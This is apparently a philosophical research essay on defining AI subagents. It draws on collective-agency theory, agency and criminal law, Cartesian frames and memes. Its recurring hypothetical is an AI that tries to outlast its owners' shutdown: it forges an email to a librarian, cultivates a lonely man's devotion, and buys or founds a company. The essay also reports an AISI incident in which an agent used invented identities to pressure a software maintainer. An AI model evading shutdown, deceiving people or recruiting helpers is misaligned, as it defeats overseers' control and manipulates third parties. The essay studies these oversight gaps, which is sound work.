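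### Whether group agents are only shorthand

Kirk Ludwig accepts that courts reach verdicts and companies sign contracts, but he denies that this involves any agent besides the people concerned. In *From Plural to Institutional Agency* (2017), he argues that the actions of companies and states can be understood entirely in terms of individuals. Bratman's review of the book explains the starting point with two people painting a house. The painting is one event, and each person is an agent of it and intends to do it together with the other, so no third agent is needed.

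Explaining how companies act requires a further idea, which Ludwig (2017) sets out in *Proxy Agency*. Under the right conditions, what one person does counts as something done by another person or a group. When a company's lawyers file bankruptcy papers, the company files for bankruptcy, and when the Senate ratifies a treaty, the United States enters into it. The lawyers and senators are real agents, and the sentences about the company and the country are a convenient way to report what those people did.

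Johannes Himmelreich argued that the dilemma is a counterexample to Ludwig's analysis, since the three judges can, as a court, find a defendant liable when most of them think otherwise. Ludwig replied in *Plural Action Sentences and Logical Form* that the objection works only against a simplified version of his analysis. A fuller version could include the court's procedure. The judges have agreed to vote on the premises and announce whatever follows, and "the court found him liable" means that they did so, which doesn't require any of them to believe he is liable.

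This seems right about the court, but someone can accept it and still believe in group agents. Somebody could in principle describe a person's actions in terms of brain cells, and this would not show that the person isn't an agent. A company may replace its whole staff over thirty years and still defend the same market, and someone could have predicted this from "the company wants to keep its market" without knowing who any of the employees were. Defenders of Ludwig's view can answer that employees, unlike brain cells, understand what they are doing and intend to do it together. The dispute is then about whether an agent has to be part of the most basic description of events or only of a useful one.

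A restriction on subagents should probably not wait for philosophers to settle whether groups are agents. If Ludwig is right, the inspector has to look for the AI's purpose among the staff, and may not find it there. In the company with the electrocution guard, for example, all three employees would tell an inspector that they opposed the pay sacrifice, but the company would still make it.

### One agent in place of many

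Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, turn the idea of a useful description into a test. It starts with a detailed causal model of the members and what each responds to. The tester then proposes a simpler model in which one rational agent replaces several of them, along with two translations. The first, τ, turns outcomes in the detailed model into outcomes in the simple one. The second, ω, does the same for interventions. The simple model is valid if, for every intervention *y* that ω can translate,

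P(τ(V) after *y*) = P(V* after ω(*y*))

where V stands for what happens in the detailed model and V* for what happens in the simple one. In other words, it makes no difference whether the tester changes the group and then simplifies, or simplifies first and then makes the corresponding change. The interventions are on mechanism variables, so they change rules, like sanding the ice for every future mouse.

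Their first example is the learning program made up of an actor and a critic, which the causal test from Kenton and colleagues divided into two agents. Suppose, with numbers chosen for illustration, that the program can press a left or a right button. The left button leads to a good state 20% of the time and the right button 70% of the time. The good state brings a reward with probability 0.9 and the bad state with probability 0.1. The critic's only aim is to predict the reward, so its estimates are

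left: 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26

right: 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66

The actor aims only for a high estimate, so it presses right. If engineers change the left button so that it leads to the good state 90% of the time, the critic's estimate for left rises to 0.82 and the actor switches to left. A single agent that wanted the reward itself would also press right before the change and left after it. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the two models agree for all such probabilities.

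The proof explains why the program as a whole steers towards good states even though, in the two-agent model, neither the actor nor the critic has any incentive to influence the state. Kenton and colleagues had suggested the one-agent model but gave no argument for it. However, the program is one agent only for the interventions that the translation covers. The one-agent model contains no critic, so it can't be used to predict what would happen if somebody tampered with the critic's estimates.

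The actor and the critic form one agent despite having different goals, but two agents with the same goal may fail to form one. In another example from the paper, two agents each choose 0 or 1. Each gets 2 if both choose 1, 1 if both choose 0, and nothing if they differ. If each picks the best reply to the other's choice, they can get stuck on 0, because neither gains by switching alone. A single agent controlling both choices would always pick 1 for both, so the simple model excludes an outcome that can occur. But if each agent chooses on the assumption that the other will then adapt, both choose 1, and the simple model is valid.

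This test improves on merging all decisions that serve the same utility into one agent. If an AI and an independent archivist both want to keep the weather records online but sometimes get in each other's way, the test can treat them as separate agents. But the tester must know how each of them reasons about the other, which is hard to learn about a system that may be hiding.

### When a group cannot be an agent

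Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that a group's policy never changes if two conditions hold. First, every member whose choices make up the group's decision has a fixed policy, which stays the same whatever changes elsewhere. Second, the simple model does not lump together different situations that the group's decision depends on. The result also assumes that every change in the simple model corresponds to some change in the detailed one. It rules out some collective agents, because a group whose policy never changes is an agent only in the trivial sense in which a constant utility function makes anything an agent.

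To see why the second condition matters, suppose a hundred clerks follow a manual's instructions to pay small invoices and query large ones. If the simple model includes only the arrival of an invoice, a general rise in prices will look like a change of policy, because the company used to pay its invoices and now queries them. If the model also includes the amounts, it will show that the policy hasn't changed.

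Few companies are so rigid, so the result will seldom rule out that a company is an agent. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest using it in supervising AI instead. In some proposals, two AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge, which works only if the two do not secretly cooperate. If their policies were fixed, the result could help rule out secret cooperation. But whether a policy is fixed depends on how long a round lasts, as with the language model that learns halfway through a conversation that the heater now cools.

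### Five countries with a thousand citizens

Real groups will fit a one-agent model only approximately. To measure how well, Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in all. Each country votes on how much to pollute, and each citizen has the utility

*aq* − *bq*² − *dW*²

where *q* is the country's own pollution, *W* is the world's total, and *a*, *b* and *d* differ between citizens. The simple model treats each country as one agent with a utility of the same form, *Aq* − *Bq*² − *DW*². If every country does the best it can given what the others do, each pollutes

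*q* = *A*/(2*B*) − (*D*/*B*)*W*

The researchers then lowered *a* for individual citizens by different amounts, as a tax or a campaign might. They trained a neural network on 1,000 sets of these changes to translate them into a new value of *A*/*B* for each country, and tested it on another 500. They compared it with a baseline that assumes the changes don't affect pollution.

They tried three voting rules. Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule, citizens report their preferences, and payments between them make honest reporting each citizen's best strategy. The country then chooses the level with the highest total utility for its citizens. Under median voting, the country adopts the median of the levels its citizens want. Under the random dictator rule, each country picks one citizen by lottery and follows that citizen's preferences.

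| Voting rule | Error of the country-as-agent model | Error of the baseline | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% lower |
| Median | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | 9.3% higher |

The errors are average distances between predicted and actual pollution, added up over the five countries.

Jørgensen and colleagues knew in advance that the first rule would do well, because adding up the citizens' utilities gives a country utility of exactly the assumed form. The remaining error comes from the network's imperfect learning. The result for median voting was not guaranteed, and they took it as a sign that countries that vote this way behave much like single agents.

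That reading is too generous, because the simple model can fit almost anything. Any five levels of pollution, even random ones, are exactly what five rational countries would choose if each country's *A*/*B* equals 2(*q* + (*D*/*B*)*W*). Some translation would therefore fit perfectly under any deterministic voting rule, however bad. The low error under median voting shows mainly that a network could learn the translation from a thousand examples. Jørgensen and colleagues do not restrict translations in general, and think any further limits have to come from the context.

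The failure of the random dictator model is also easy to misread, because after each lottery every country perfectly pursues the preferences of one person. The network can't predict whose preferences those will be because it has no information about the draw. A company that changed its chief executive by lottery every morning would be just as hard to predict if treated as one lasting agent, though it might be very single-minded on any given day. Jørgensen and colleagues present the simulation as a proof of concept and say that they put simplicity before realism.

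### Splitting one agent into many

If many agents can sometimes be treated as one, one agent can also be treated as many. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, represent an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes, which gives more weight to the outcomes it favours. Component subagents combine by logarithmic pooling. The whole gives each outcome a probability proportional to

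P₁^β₁ × P₂^β₂ × … × Pₙ^βₙ

where P₁ to Pₙ are the probabilities that the components give to the outcome, and the weights β are zero or more and add up to 1.

With two outcomes, pooling takes a geometric mean of the odds. Suppose, again only for illustration, that a company favours opening a new depot by odds of 2 to 1. Two equally weighted subagents with odds of 8 to 1 in favour and 2 to 1 against combine to give these odds, because √(8 × ½) = 2. Two with odds of 16 to 1 in favour and 4 to 1 against give the same result. Three equally weighted subagents with odds of 16 to 1 in favour, even odds, and 2 to 1 against also do, because the cube root of 16 × 1 × ½ is 2.

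Lee and colleagues prove that such a division exists whenever the set of outcomes is finite, each outcome has a probability above zero, and at least two components have positive weight. The agent can then be divided into any number of components from two upwards, all different from one another and from the whole.

Under a second theorem, an observer can choose some of the components beforehand. Suppose the observer claims that the company contains a subagent that opposes the depot by 100 to 1. Adding two components with odds of 40 to 1 and 20 to 1 in favour restores the company's odds of 2 to 1, if all three have equal weight. So the company's behaviour cannot refute even a very implausible claim about one of its parts, as long as the observer may add other parts to balance it.

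Behaviour alone does not show how many agents are present. An inspector who sees only how often a company opens depots has no grounds for reporting one agent instead of two or two thousand. A rule that allowed an AI to create at most three agents would be meaningless if the AI's lawyers could choose how to count them.

An obvious fix is to count only components that benefit from belonging to the whole. Lee and colleagues also study this, measuring a component's welfare by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the outcome and asking whether its average welfare is higher under the pooled distribution than under its own. With only two outcomes, if two components have different distributions, one can gain only if the other loses. With three or more outcomes, all the components can gain. If the whole instead takes a weighted average of the components' probabilities, which is like letting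 a randomly chosen component decide, no component can gain unless another loses.

The repair excludes the depot examples but does not produce a unique count. Lee and colleagues show that a component that benefits from belonging to a whole still benefits if its distribution changes slightly. An observer can therefore shift two components' distributions slightly in opposite directions without changing the pooled distribution, and every member still benefits.

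The theorems do not show that a company or a neural network really contains thousands of agents. Lee and colleagues note that the components need not match any identifiable part of a trained model. The divisions resemble the labels under which a warming rock counts as a computer. An inspector could exclude most of them with the same kind of requirement, by insisting that each component correspond to a physical part, such as a department with its own staff and budget. But the inspector would then have to look inside again and decide where one part stops and the next begins.

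### An AI that founds, buys or hires a company

Suppose an AI wants its weather records to stay online after its owners switch it off. It could pay an existing storage company to host them, buy that company, or found a new one. None of the philosophers or researchers in this dispute applied their accounts to this case, so what follows extends those accounts.

Merely hiring the firm does not create a new agent under any of these accounts. For French, and for List and Pettit, the firm was already an agent, assuming it has a working structure and makes coherent decisions. For Ludwig, it was a number of people in posts and still is. Under Jørgensen and colleagues' test, a model in which the firm pursues profit probably still predicts its behavior best. If another customer offered more for the same disks, the firm might drop the weather records as soon as the contract allowed.

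Buying the firm doesn't create an agent either, and it may remove one. The staff, organization chart and servers stay the same, so French would presumably find the same agent with a new policy. But if the AI dismisses the board and makes every decision itself, the firm no longer combines its members' judgments, and List and Pettit would have less reason to call it an agent separate from the AI. Under Jørgensen and colleagues' test, the two might count as one agent. The AI would set targets and the firm would pursue them, much as the actor follows the critic, and treating the pair as one agent that wants the records online might predict everything they do.

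A new company is the most likely case of a new agent, but the accounts disagree about when that agent begins to exist. French's account requires a structure and a decision made according to it, so the agent could exist within hours of the company's registration, even if the AI holds every post. On List and Pettit's account, the agent would not exist until the company had members and a procedure that kept their judgments consistent.

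Pettit holds that people become a group agent by undertaking to reason as a group. Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, points out that it is hard to see how they could take this step together without already being an agent. This puzzle is less pressing when an AI founds the group, because the AI can write the group's procedure itself and hire people who agree one at a time to follow it.

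Writing the company's voting procedure also gives the AI considerable control. In the contract case, the outcome depends on whether the three judges vote on liability or on the premises. An AI founder that could predict its directors' opinions could likewise choose which questions they vote on, and so choose much of what the company does without giving anyone an order. The company's decisions could then differ from what every director wanted, which would make the company look independent by List and Pettit's standard but could also make it useful to the AI.

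Under the test from Jørgensen and colleagues, registration makes no difference by itself. The agent appears when the company responds to changes in a way that a single goal predicts. This could take months, and the inspector would have to choose which changes to try. On Ludwig's account, no new agent ever appears, however large the company grows. The theorem from Lee and colleagues doesn't determine when an agent appears either, because it allows any number of agents once there is behaviour to divide.

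A rule that forbade only the creation of agents would do very little about companies. Under French's account, the rule would stop the AI from registering a storage firm but not from buying an existing one, along with its staff, servers and bank account.

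## What makes an agent subordinate, and the case of human helpers

The people who work at a storage firm are clearly agents, whether or not the firm itself is one. We can therefore use human helpers, such as the employee and the seduced human in *The subagent problem is really hard*, to examine subordination separately from the question of what counts as an agent.

A helper might count as an AI's subagent under at least four possible tests: the AI created it, the AI controls it, the two share a goal, or the AI would have acted differently if it could not have relied on the helper.

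### Five helpers

Suppose the owners of the weather-record AI will switch it off on Friday, and it wants the records to stay online afterwards. Five people help it:

- The AI hires a technician for its storage firm. Every morning it sends her a list of missing copies, and she restores them because that is her job.
- A freelance programmer writes a program that copies files from one computer to another, for a fixed fee. Nobody has told him what the files are.
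- A librarian receives an email from her director, telling her to add the records to the library's backups. The AI forged it.
- A lonely man has talked to the AI every night for a year. He has come to care about the records as much as it does, and would pay for their storage himself.
- A student spends her Sunday evenings copying any new public dataset she finds to her own website. The AI has never contacted her, but it has noticed her habit and leaves the records where she will find them.

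The AI created none of these people, so a strict test of creation excludes all five. A rule based on this test would forbid the AI to write one small program but allow it to hire a thousand technicians. The same gap allowed the AI to buy a company it was forbidden to found.

A looser test is whether the AI created the person's role. It created the technician's job, the programmer's commission, the librarian's false belief and the man's devotion. But it also caused the student to copy these particular records, by leaving them where she would come across them. If causing someone to do a particular task is enough to create a subagent, then a postman is a subagent of anyone who posts a letter.

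### Control

Control is closer to what people usually mean by subordination. Let's say the AI controls a person if it can change what they do by changing what it tells them. The AI controls the technician, because if it asks her to put the copies in Norway instead of Canada, they go to Norway. It also controls the librarian as long as she believes the emails. The AI told the programmer what result it wanted but not how to achieve it, and it can't direct him once the job is done. It can't direct the student at all, although it can choose what she comes across.

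The lonely man is harder to classify. He would do most of what the AI asked, but if it told him to delete the records, he might refuse out of loyalty to the goal it gave him.

In an earlier post, *Detecting agents and subagents*, Armstrong suggested a way to test for control. He proposed finding powerful agents by asking which part of the world would be the most valuable to know about or change at a given moment. If an AI creates a powerful subagent and still controls it, changing the AI's goal is very valuable, because the AI will then redirect the subagent. If the AI has given up control, changing its goal achieves much less.

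The same thought experiment works on a smaller scale. If somebody changed the weather AI's goals on Wednesday so that they concerned only chess, the technician would get a different list on Thursday morning, but the man would go on paying for storage.

A commenter pointed out that Armstrong's proposal is limited as a general detector because it defines powerful things rather than subagents. Armstrong had said much the same, adding that anything it wrongly picked out would at least be important. The proposal would probably miss a technician who restores a few files.

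Control also fails as a test when the owners most need an answer. Once they switch the AI off on Friday, it controls nobody. The technician waits for a list that doesn't come, but the man, whom the AI controlled less firmly, is still paying the bill on Saturday. A rule based on control would also give the AI a reason to let its helpers go before anyone inspected them.

### Shared goals and reliance

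A test based on shared goals picks out nearly the opposite people. The man clearly passes, but the others fail because the technician wants her wages, the programmer wants his fee, and the librarian wants to do what her director asks. By this test, an AI could run a company with ten thousand employees and have no subagents if none of the employees shared its goals.

The result depends on which goal the inspector considers. All five people want to copy some files, so they all share the AI's immediate aim. The student may also share the longer-term goal of keeping the records online for years, since she wants public data to stay public. The independent archivist from the earlier examples shares that goal completely, though he has never heard of the AI and would carry on without it.

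Defining a subagent as anyone the AI relies on covers all five helpers. Without the technician, the AI would have hired somebody else, and without the student, it would have left the records in another place. But the definition also covers the engineers at the local power station, because the AI would have bought a generator if it could not have relied on them. If they are subagents, so is almost everyone whose work keeps a city running, and the AI could hardly do anything without using a subagent.

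The test can also miss a real helper. Suppose the AI sends the same affectionate messages to a thousand strangers, and only the lonely man responds. The AI would have sent the same messages if he had never been born, so it did not rely on him in particular. He therefore fails the test, even though he is the only one who helps it. If we say instead that the AI relied on the crowd to contain someone like him, then the subagent is the whole crowd, including the 999 people who did nothing.

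| Helper | Created by the AI | Controlled by the AI | Shares its long-term goal | AI relied on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technician | No | Yes, until Friday | No | Yes |
| Programmer | No | Only as to the result | No | Yes |
| Librarian | No | Yes, while she is deceived | No | Yes |
| Lonely man | No, though it created his goal | Mostly | Yes | Not if it wrote to a thousand people |
| Student | No | No | Roughly, by chance | Yes |

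Combining the tests does not solve the problem. If a subagent must pass both the control test and the reliance test, the technician and the librarian qualify, but the man may not. If passing any one test is enough, the engineers at the power station are subagents again.

The owners mainly want to know who will continue the task after Friday. That depends more on each person's reasons for acting than on their relation to the AI. The student will continue because she likes collecting data. The programmer has moved on to other work, but his program will keep copying files if somebody leaves it running.

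### Whether an AI can recruit people

An AI agent has already tried to recruit someone by deception. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times and found that agents had taken unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of the runs. In the most serious case, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent invented several identities and used them to pressure the maintainer of public software to accept a harmful change. The maintainer refused, but anyone who had approved the change in good faith would have been in the same position as the librarian.

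AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some of the usual safeguards, and it cannot say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. It is also unclear whether the agent thought it was dealing with a real person. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, recreated the exercise in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. But it also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

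The evidence on honest and less honest persuasion is better. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In three of them, people rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after talking to an AI or a human persuader. Elite debaters, who had chosen the topics and prepared for them, moved opinions 8.3 points further than an unrelated chat did. AI moved them 4.6 points further than the debaters did. In the fourth, people could give away part of a £1 bonus. AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and professional fundraisers by about 7.

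The advantage seems to come from the amount of information AI can supply. When the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a person, it did no better than coached debaters. Its effect on opinions also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people who took part in a follow-up five to ten months later. Its effect on a new donation decision was undetectable after about four and a half months.

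An AI that needs one favour from one person could use such an effect before it fades. The results give much less support to the idea that an AI can produce a devoted follower. But they don't refute it, because the conversations about politics typically lasted 14 minutes, whereas the lonely man talked to his AI every night for a year.

### Agents and subagents in American law

Courts also have to decide who acts for whom, and the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), part of an influential summary of American law, defines "subagent". Under the Restatement, agency exists when one person, the principal, agrees that another, the agent, will act on the principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control, and the agent consents.

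A subagent is a person an agent appoints to do something the agent has agreed to do for the principal. The agent needs authority to appoint a subagent and is responsible to the principal for what the subagent does. For example, a woman hires an estate agent to sell her house, and the estate agent appoints a colleague, with her permission, to negotiate with buyers. The colleague is then an agent of both the woman and the estate agent and owes loyalty to both.

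Armstrong worried about nearly the reverse. His subagents carry out a task that the owners no longer control and may not know about. If the estate agent secretly appointed somebody to sell the house after she had been dismissed, the law would not recognise that person as the owner's subagent merely because she had chosen them.

Under the *Restatement*, a principal's death works as a kind of off switch, because the agent's actual authority ends as soon as the agent learns of it. The authority of a company's agents generally ends when the company ceases to exist. But these rules end only the agent's right to act for the principal. If the technician keeps restoring files without authority, the records stay online.

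These rules apply between persons, which include companies but currently not computer programs. One uniform act on computer transactions uses the term "electronic agent" for a program that acts for somebody without human review. Kleinberger (2011) describes that label as "oxymoronic" in a textbook on agency law. The weather AI therefore could not be anyone's legal agent or principal. If it ran a company, its technician would be an agent of the company.

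To decide when an employer is liable, the *Restatement* counts an agent as an employee if the principal controls, or has the right to control, the "manner and means" of the work. The technician is an employee by this test even if nobody has told her how to do her work for years, as long as the firm has the right to. Glencoe's *Business and Personal Law*, a school textbook, describes an independent contractor as someone who performs a particular task for a proprietor. The programmer fits that description because he agreed to supply a program and kept control over how to write it.

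The distinction between employees and contractors affects liability. An employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit within the scope of their employment. An act falls outside that scope if it is part of an independent course of conduct that the employee does not intend to serve any purpose of the employer. If a rule against subagents used the same distinction, an AI could comply by buying results from contractors.

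### Innocent agents

Criminal law has a category for people like the librarian. Under the doctrine of innocent agency, someone who uses another person as an instrument to commit a crime is guilty of it as if they had acted themselves. *Innocent agency*, from the Australian Attorney-General's Department, illustrates the doctrine with a nineteenth-century English case. A mother who wanted her baby to die gave the baby's nurse a vial of poison and said it was medicine. The nurse did not use it, but her five-year-old son found it and gave the baby a fatal dose. The law treated the boy's act as the mother's, so she was guilty of murder.

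The mother had not planned on the boy and would have acted the same way if he had not existed, so he was not her subagent by the test of reliance. She also did not control him or share a goal with him.

The Virginia Supreme Court's *Bailey v. Com* (1985) concerns people much more like the student. One evening in 1983, Joseph Bailey and Gordon Murdock exchanged threats over citizens' band radio. Bailey knew that Murdock was drunk, had poor eyesight and owned a handgun. He told Murdock to wait on his porch with the gun because he was coming to get him. Then he telephoned the police and reported that Murdock was on the porch with a gun and threatening to shoot up the neighbourhood. Three officers arrived, Murdock opened fire, and they shot him. Before he died, he said he hadn't known they were the police.

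A jury convicted Bailey of involuntary manslaughter. He argued on appeal that the officers had killed Murdock, and that he was at home two miles away and controlled nobody. The court replied that a person who commits a crime through an "innocent or unwitting agent" counts as the direct perpetrator, and later Virginia decisions cite the case for that rule.

The officers were doing their ordinary job. Bailey predicted how they would respond to a report of a gunman and set up the situation to use that response, without changing what they wanted or giving them orders. The student's case differs mainly because the AI told her nothing, while Bailey lied to the officers. A court might find it harder to call her an innocent agent if everything she knew about the records was true.

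Innocent agency requires that the instigator cause the other person's conduct. In the Australian guide's example, a passenger who plies a driver with drinks, with the driver's knowledge, has helped with the offence of drunk driving, while a passenger who adds alcohol without the driver realising has brought the offence about. The Model Penal Code, a model for American criminal law reprinted in *Accomplice Liability*, also separates causing "an innocent or irresponsible person" to do something from being the accomplice of someone who does it. Williams (1992), in *Innocent Agency and Causation*, stresses that the doctrine does not make the instigator an accessory, because the innocent person has committed no crime to be an accessory to.

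If keeping the records online were a crime and a human fraudster had taken the AI's place, the law would probably treat the librarian's act as the fraudster's. The lonely man knew what he was doing and wanted to do it, so he would have committed the crime himself, and the fraudster would more naturally count as his accomplice. However, the Australian guide says that prosecutors need not prove that an "innocent" agent was innocent.

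This is a sensible way to assign blame, but it has the wrong emphasis for someone trying to stop a task. The librarian will probably stop when she learns the truth, but the man already knows it, so telling him is unlikely to make him stop.

### Looking backwards

Courts can apply these categories because they usually start with a harm and a defendant. In Bailey's case, the prosecutor had to establish what one man had said and what three officers did as a result. Before the shooting, the officers were answering a call much like any other. An inspector would have had to know about the radio conversation, Murdock's eyesight and Bailey's intentions to recognise the officers in advance as unwitting agents.

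The poisoning is even harder to detect beforehand. Until the boy found the vial, nothing connected him to the mother's plan. An inspector listing her agents would have had to include anyone who might pick up the vial, and almost none of them would have touched it.

Innocent agency also applies only to crimes. Keeping weather records online is legal, so the doctrine would not cover any of the five helpers, even if the AI's owners objected to the project. The law of agency applies more widely, but it requires consent and a right to control, and an AI can get help without either. The student, for example, has not consented to act for the AI.

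Holding people responsible after the fact can still change what they do beforehand. The owners might act differently if they had to answer for the thousand programs, and the prospect of prison deters some people who might otherwise deceive a nurse. But that prospect may not deter an AI that expects its owners to switch it off on Friday whatever it does.

### One agent's choices within another's

A mathematical definition of "subagent" avoids questions about consent and intention altogether. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, describe a situation as a table. Each row is an option for the agent, each column is a possible state of the environment (including what other agents do), and each cell contains the world that results. Formally, a Cartesian frame over a set of possible worlds W is

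C = (A, E, ·)

where A is the set of the agent's options, E is the set of the environment's states, and · is a function that assigns a world *a* · *e* in W to every option *a* and state *e*.

Now take a second frame over the same worlds, D = (B, F, ⋆). A morphism from C to D is a pair of functions. The function *g* turns each option in A into an option in B, while *h* goes in the opposite direction and turns each state in F into a state in E. They must satisfy

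*a* · *h*(*f*) = *g*(*a*) ⋆ *f*

for every *a* in A and every *f* in F. In other words, the first agent's option has the same result in the translated state as the translated option has for the second agent in the original state.

The definition of a subagent uses a special frame, ⊥, in which the agent can choose any world in W and the environment has only one state. C is a subagent of D if every morphism from C to ⊥ consists of a morphism from C to D followed by one from D to ⊥. Garrabrant and colleagues show that this is equivalent to a more practical condition: for every state *e* in E, there is a state *f* in F and a morphism (*g*, *h*) from C to D, possibly different for each *e*, such that *h*(*f*) = *e*.

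Suppose the records stay online only if the AI pays the storage bill and the technician restores the missing copies. Her frame, C, is

| | AI pays | AI does not pay |
|---|---|---|
| Technician restores the copies | Online | Lost |
| Technician does not restore them | Lost | Lost |

The AI and the technician together can choose whether the records stay online. As a team, they have a frame D with two options, "keep" and "lose", which lead to the worlds Online and Lost. D's environment has one state, *f*, since nothing outside the team matters here.

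To show that the technician is a subagent of the team, we need a morphism for each column of her table:

| State to reach, *h*(*f*) | *g*(restores) | *g*(does not restore) | Worlds in her table | Worlds in the team's table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI pays | Keep | Lose | Online, Lost | Online, Lost |
| AI does not pay | Lose | Lose | Lost, Lost | Lost, Lost |

The condition holds because the worlds match in both rows. If the AI pays, the technician's choice determines what the team does. If it doesn't, the team loses the records whatever she chooses. In both cases, her choice lies within the team's.

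The AI's frame has its own payment in the rows and her work in the columns, but it has the same four entries as her frame. If we translate "restores" as "pays" and "does not restore" as "does not pay", in both directions, we get a morphism that reaches both columns, so she is a subagent of the AI itself. By the same argument, the AI is a subagent of hers.

This symmetry disappears if the worlds contain more detail. Suppose they also record who did their part, so that the four cells of her table contain four different worlds:

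| | AI pays | AI does not pay |
|---|---|---|
| Technician restores the copies | *w*₁ | *w*₂ |
| Technician does not restore them | *w*₃ | *w*₄ |

A morphism that reaches her first column would need a column in the AI's table containing both *w*₁ and *w*₃, but each column there contains either *w*₁ and *w*₂ or *w*₃ and *w*₄. She is no longer a subagent of the AI, nor is the AI a subagent of her, though both are still subagents of the team. Garrabrant and colleagues provide functions for moving between coarse and detailed worlds, but their definition doesn't determine which level an inspector should use.

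The technician is what they call a multiplicative subagent of the team, because the team's action consists of her action combined with the AI's. An additive subagent faces the same environment with fewer options. In their example, a driver who can take the seaside road, the highway or a country road commits herself to avoiding the country road. The driver after the commitment is an additive subagent of the driver before it. They prove that every subagent relation combines these two. If C is a subagent of D, then C is a multiplicative subagent of some frame that is an additive subagent of D, though one of the two steps may change nothing.

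The definition works best for component subagents. Garrabrant and colleagues want to say, for example, that a personal assistant is a subagent of a corporation and its sales department but not of its finance department. The restricted driver shows that the definition also covers one agent at different times. It is much less suited to Armstrong's problem. Every frame is a subagent of ⊥, so being a subagent of something does not distinguish one frame from another.

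A frame doesn't include an agent's history. If the freelance programmer has the same options and faces the same environment, his table is the same whether the AI commissioned him or found him already at work. A frame also omits goals, because Garrabrant and colleagues compare what agents can do rather than what they prefer, and leave utility and probability to later work.

For the same reason, persuasion does not change a person's frame. Before he met the AI, the lonely man could either pay to store weather records or refuse, and he can still do either. A year of conversation has changed which row of the table he will choose, but not which rows he has. Unless the AI has also given him money or a password, his frame is the same as on the first night, and he is no more the AI's subagent now than he was then.

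## Memes as agents

The AI needed a year of nightly conversation to win over the lonely man. An idea that spreads from person to person could reach far more people, including those the AI never contacts. In Armstrong's last hard case, a meme takes the place of the parent agent and makes everyone its subagents.

Richard Dawkins introduced the word "meme" in *The Selfish Gene* (1976). The book argues that natural selection favours genes that leave more copies of themselves, even when they do nothing for the animals that carry them. Dawkins suggested that tunes, catchphrases, fashions and ways of making pots spread in a similar way when people copy them from one another.

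Dennett took up the idea by asking who benefits, a question he considers central to all thinking about evolution. Readers of a chain letter spend time and postage on it and get nothing in return. The letter survives because it includes an instruction to copy it, so only the letter benefits, and only in the sense that more copies of it exist. Dennett's *Breaking the Spell* (2006) compares some ideas, including religious ones, to a parasite that makes an ant climb blades of grass, where a grazing animal may swallow both.

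### Selection, goals and plans

People who call a meme selfish may be making any of three claims. The weakest is that selection acts on memes. For example, the wordings of a chain letter that lead to more copies become more common. A stronger claim is that a meme behaves as if it had a goal. The strongest is that a meme plans, by representing a future state and choosing steps towards it.

For a chain letter, the claim about selection is probably true, but the claim about planning is false. The letter doesn't represent the future, and any plan to get it past a spam filter would come from a reader. The claim about goals is harder to judge, and it matters because it is the only one the intentional stance requires.

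The philosopher of biology Samir Okasha has studied when such claims are justified for organisms, though not for memes. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) gives the example of biologists who say that female rats kill malformed offspring because they know the offspring won't survive and don't want to waste resources on them. The biologists are explaining why the behaviour evolved, not what goes on in a rat's head. Okasha argues that a single trait can have a function, but only a whole organism can have a goal. It makes sense to ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what they are trying to achieve. Talking about the stag's goal therefore assumes that its traits all evolved because they contribute to the same overall end, which Okasha calls unity of purpose. He thinks this way of talking is useful, but only when that assumption holds.

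Attributing goals to something that lacks that unity is misleading. In one species of fruit fly, some males carry a variant of the X chromosome that stops them producing any sperm with a Y chromosome. This leaves them with far fewer sperm, which is bad for the fly but good for the variant. Okasha also discusses ants infected with a liver fluke. An infected ant still forages like any other, but every evening it climbs a blade of grass and clamps itself to the tip, as if it had two incompatible goals. People who carry a meme are at most divided in the same way. Somebody who forwards chain letters also goes to work and feeds the cat, so treating them as the letter's subagent would help us predict only a small part of what they do.

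The chain letter has plenty of unity, because its promise of good luck, threat of bad luck and instruction to make copies all help it spread. A political doctrine may have much less unity. Its slogans might win recruits while its long reading list drives them away, and the list might survive only because a few scholars love it. Dennett accepts a similar limit in his contribution to *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues, 2011), a set of reviews of a book by the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. He calls words the paradigm memes and grants that most Darwinian explanations work less well for large systems such as theories and religions. This counts against Armstrong's case, because an idea that could direct all of humanity would presumably be one of these large systems.

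Unity may not be enough either. According to *Agential thinking* (Veit, 2021), Okasha also expects flexible behaviour before he calls something an agent, and a letter has none. Saying "the letter wants to spread" explains why it contains the sentences it does, but does not help predict what the letter will do if circumstances change, because it does not respond to changes.

### Copying and reconstruction

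Selection can act on memes only if later versions inherit the features of earlier ones. The anthropologist Dan Sperber doubts that this usually happens. In *An objection to the memetic approach to culture* (2000), he argues that two cultural items can be very similar and linked by a chain of causes without one inheriting memes from the other. For example, when one person's laugh sets off another's, the two sound alike, but the second person already knew how to laugh.

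Supporters of memes tend to treat the stability of culture as proof that people copy accurately, but Sperber replies that this stability itself needs explaining. He thinks people mostly rebuild an idea from what they heard and what they already expect. If most people who half remember a ghost story give it the same ending, that ending will stay common even though nobody remembers the story accurately. Sperber uses the term "cultural attractor" for a form that reconstructions converge on.

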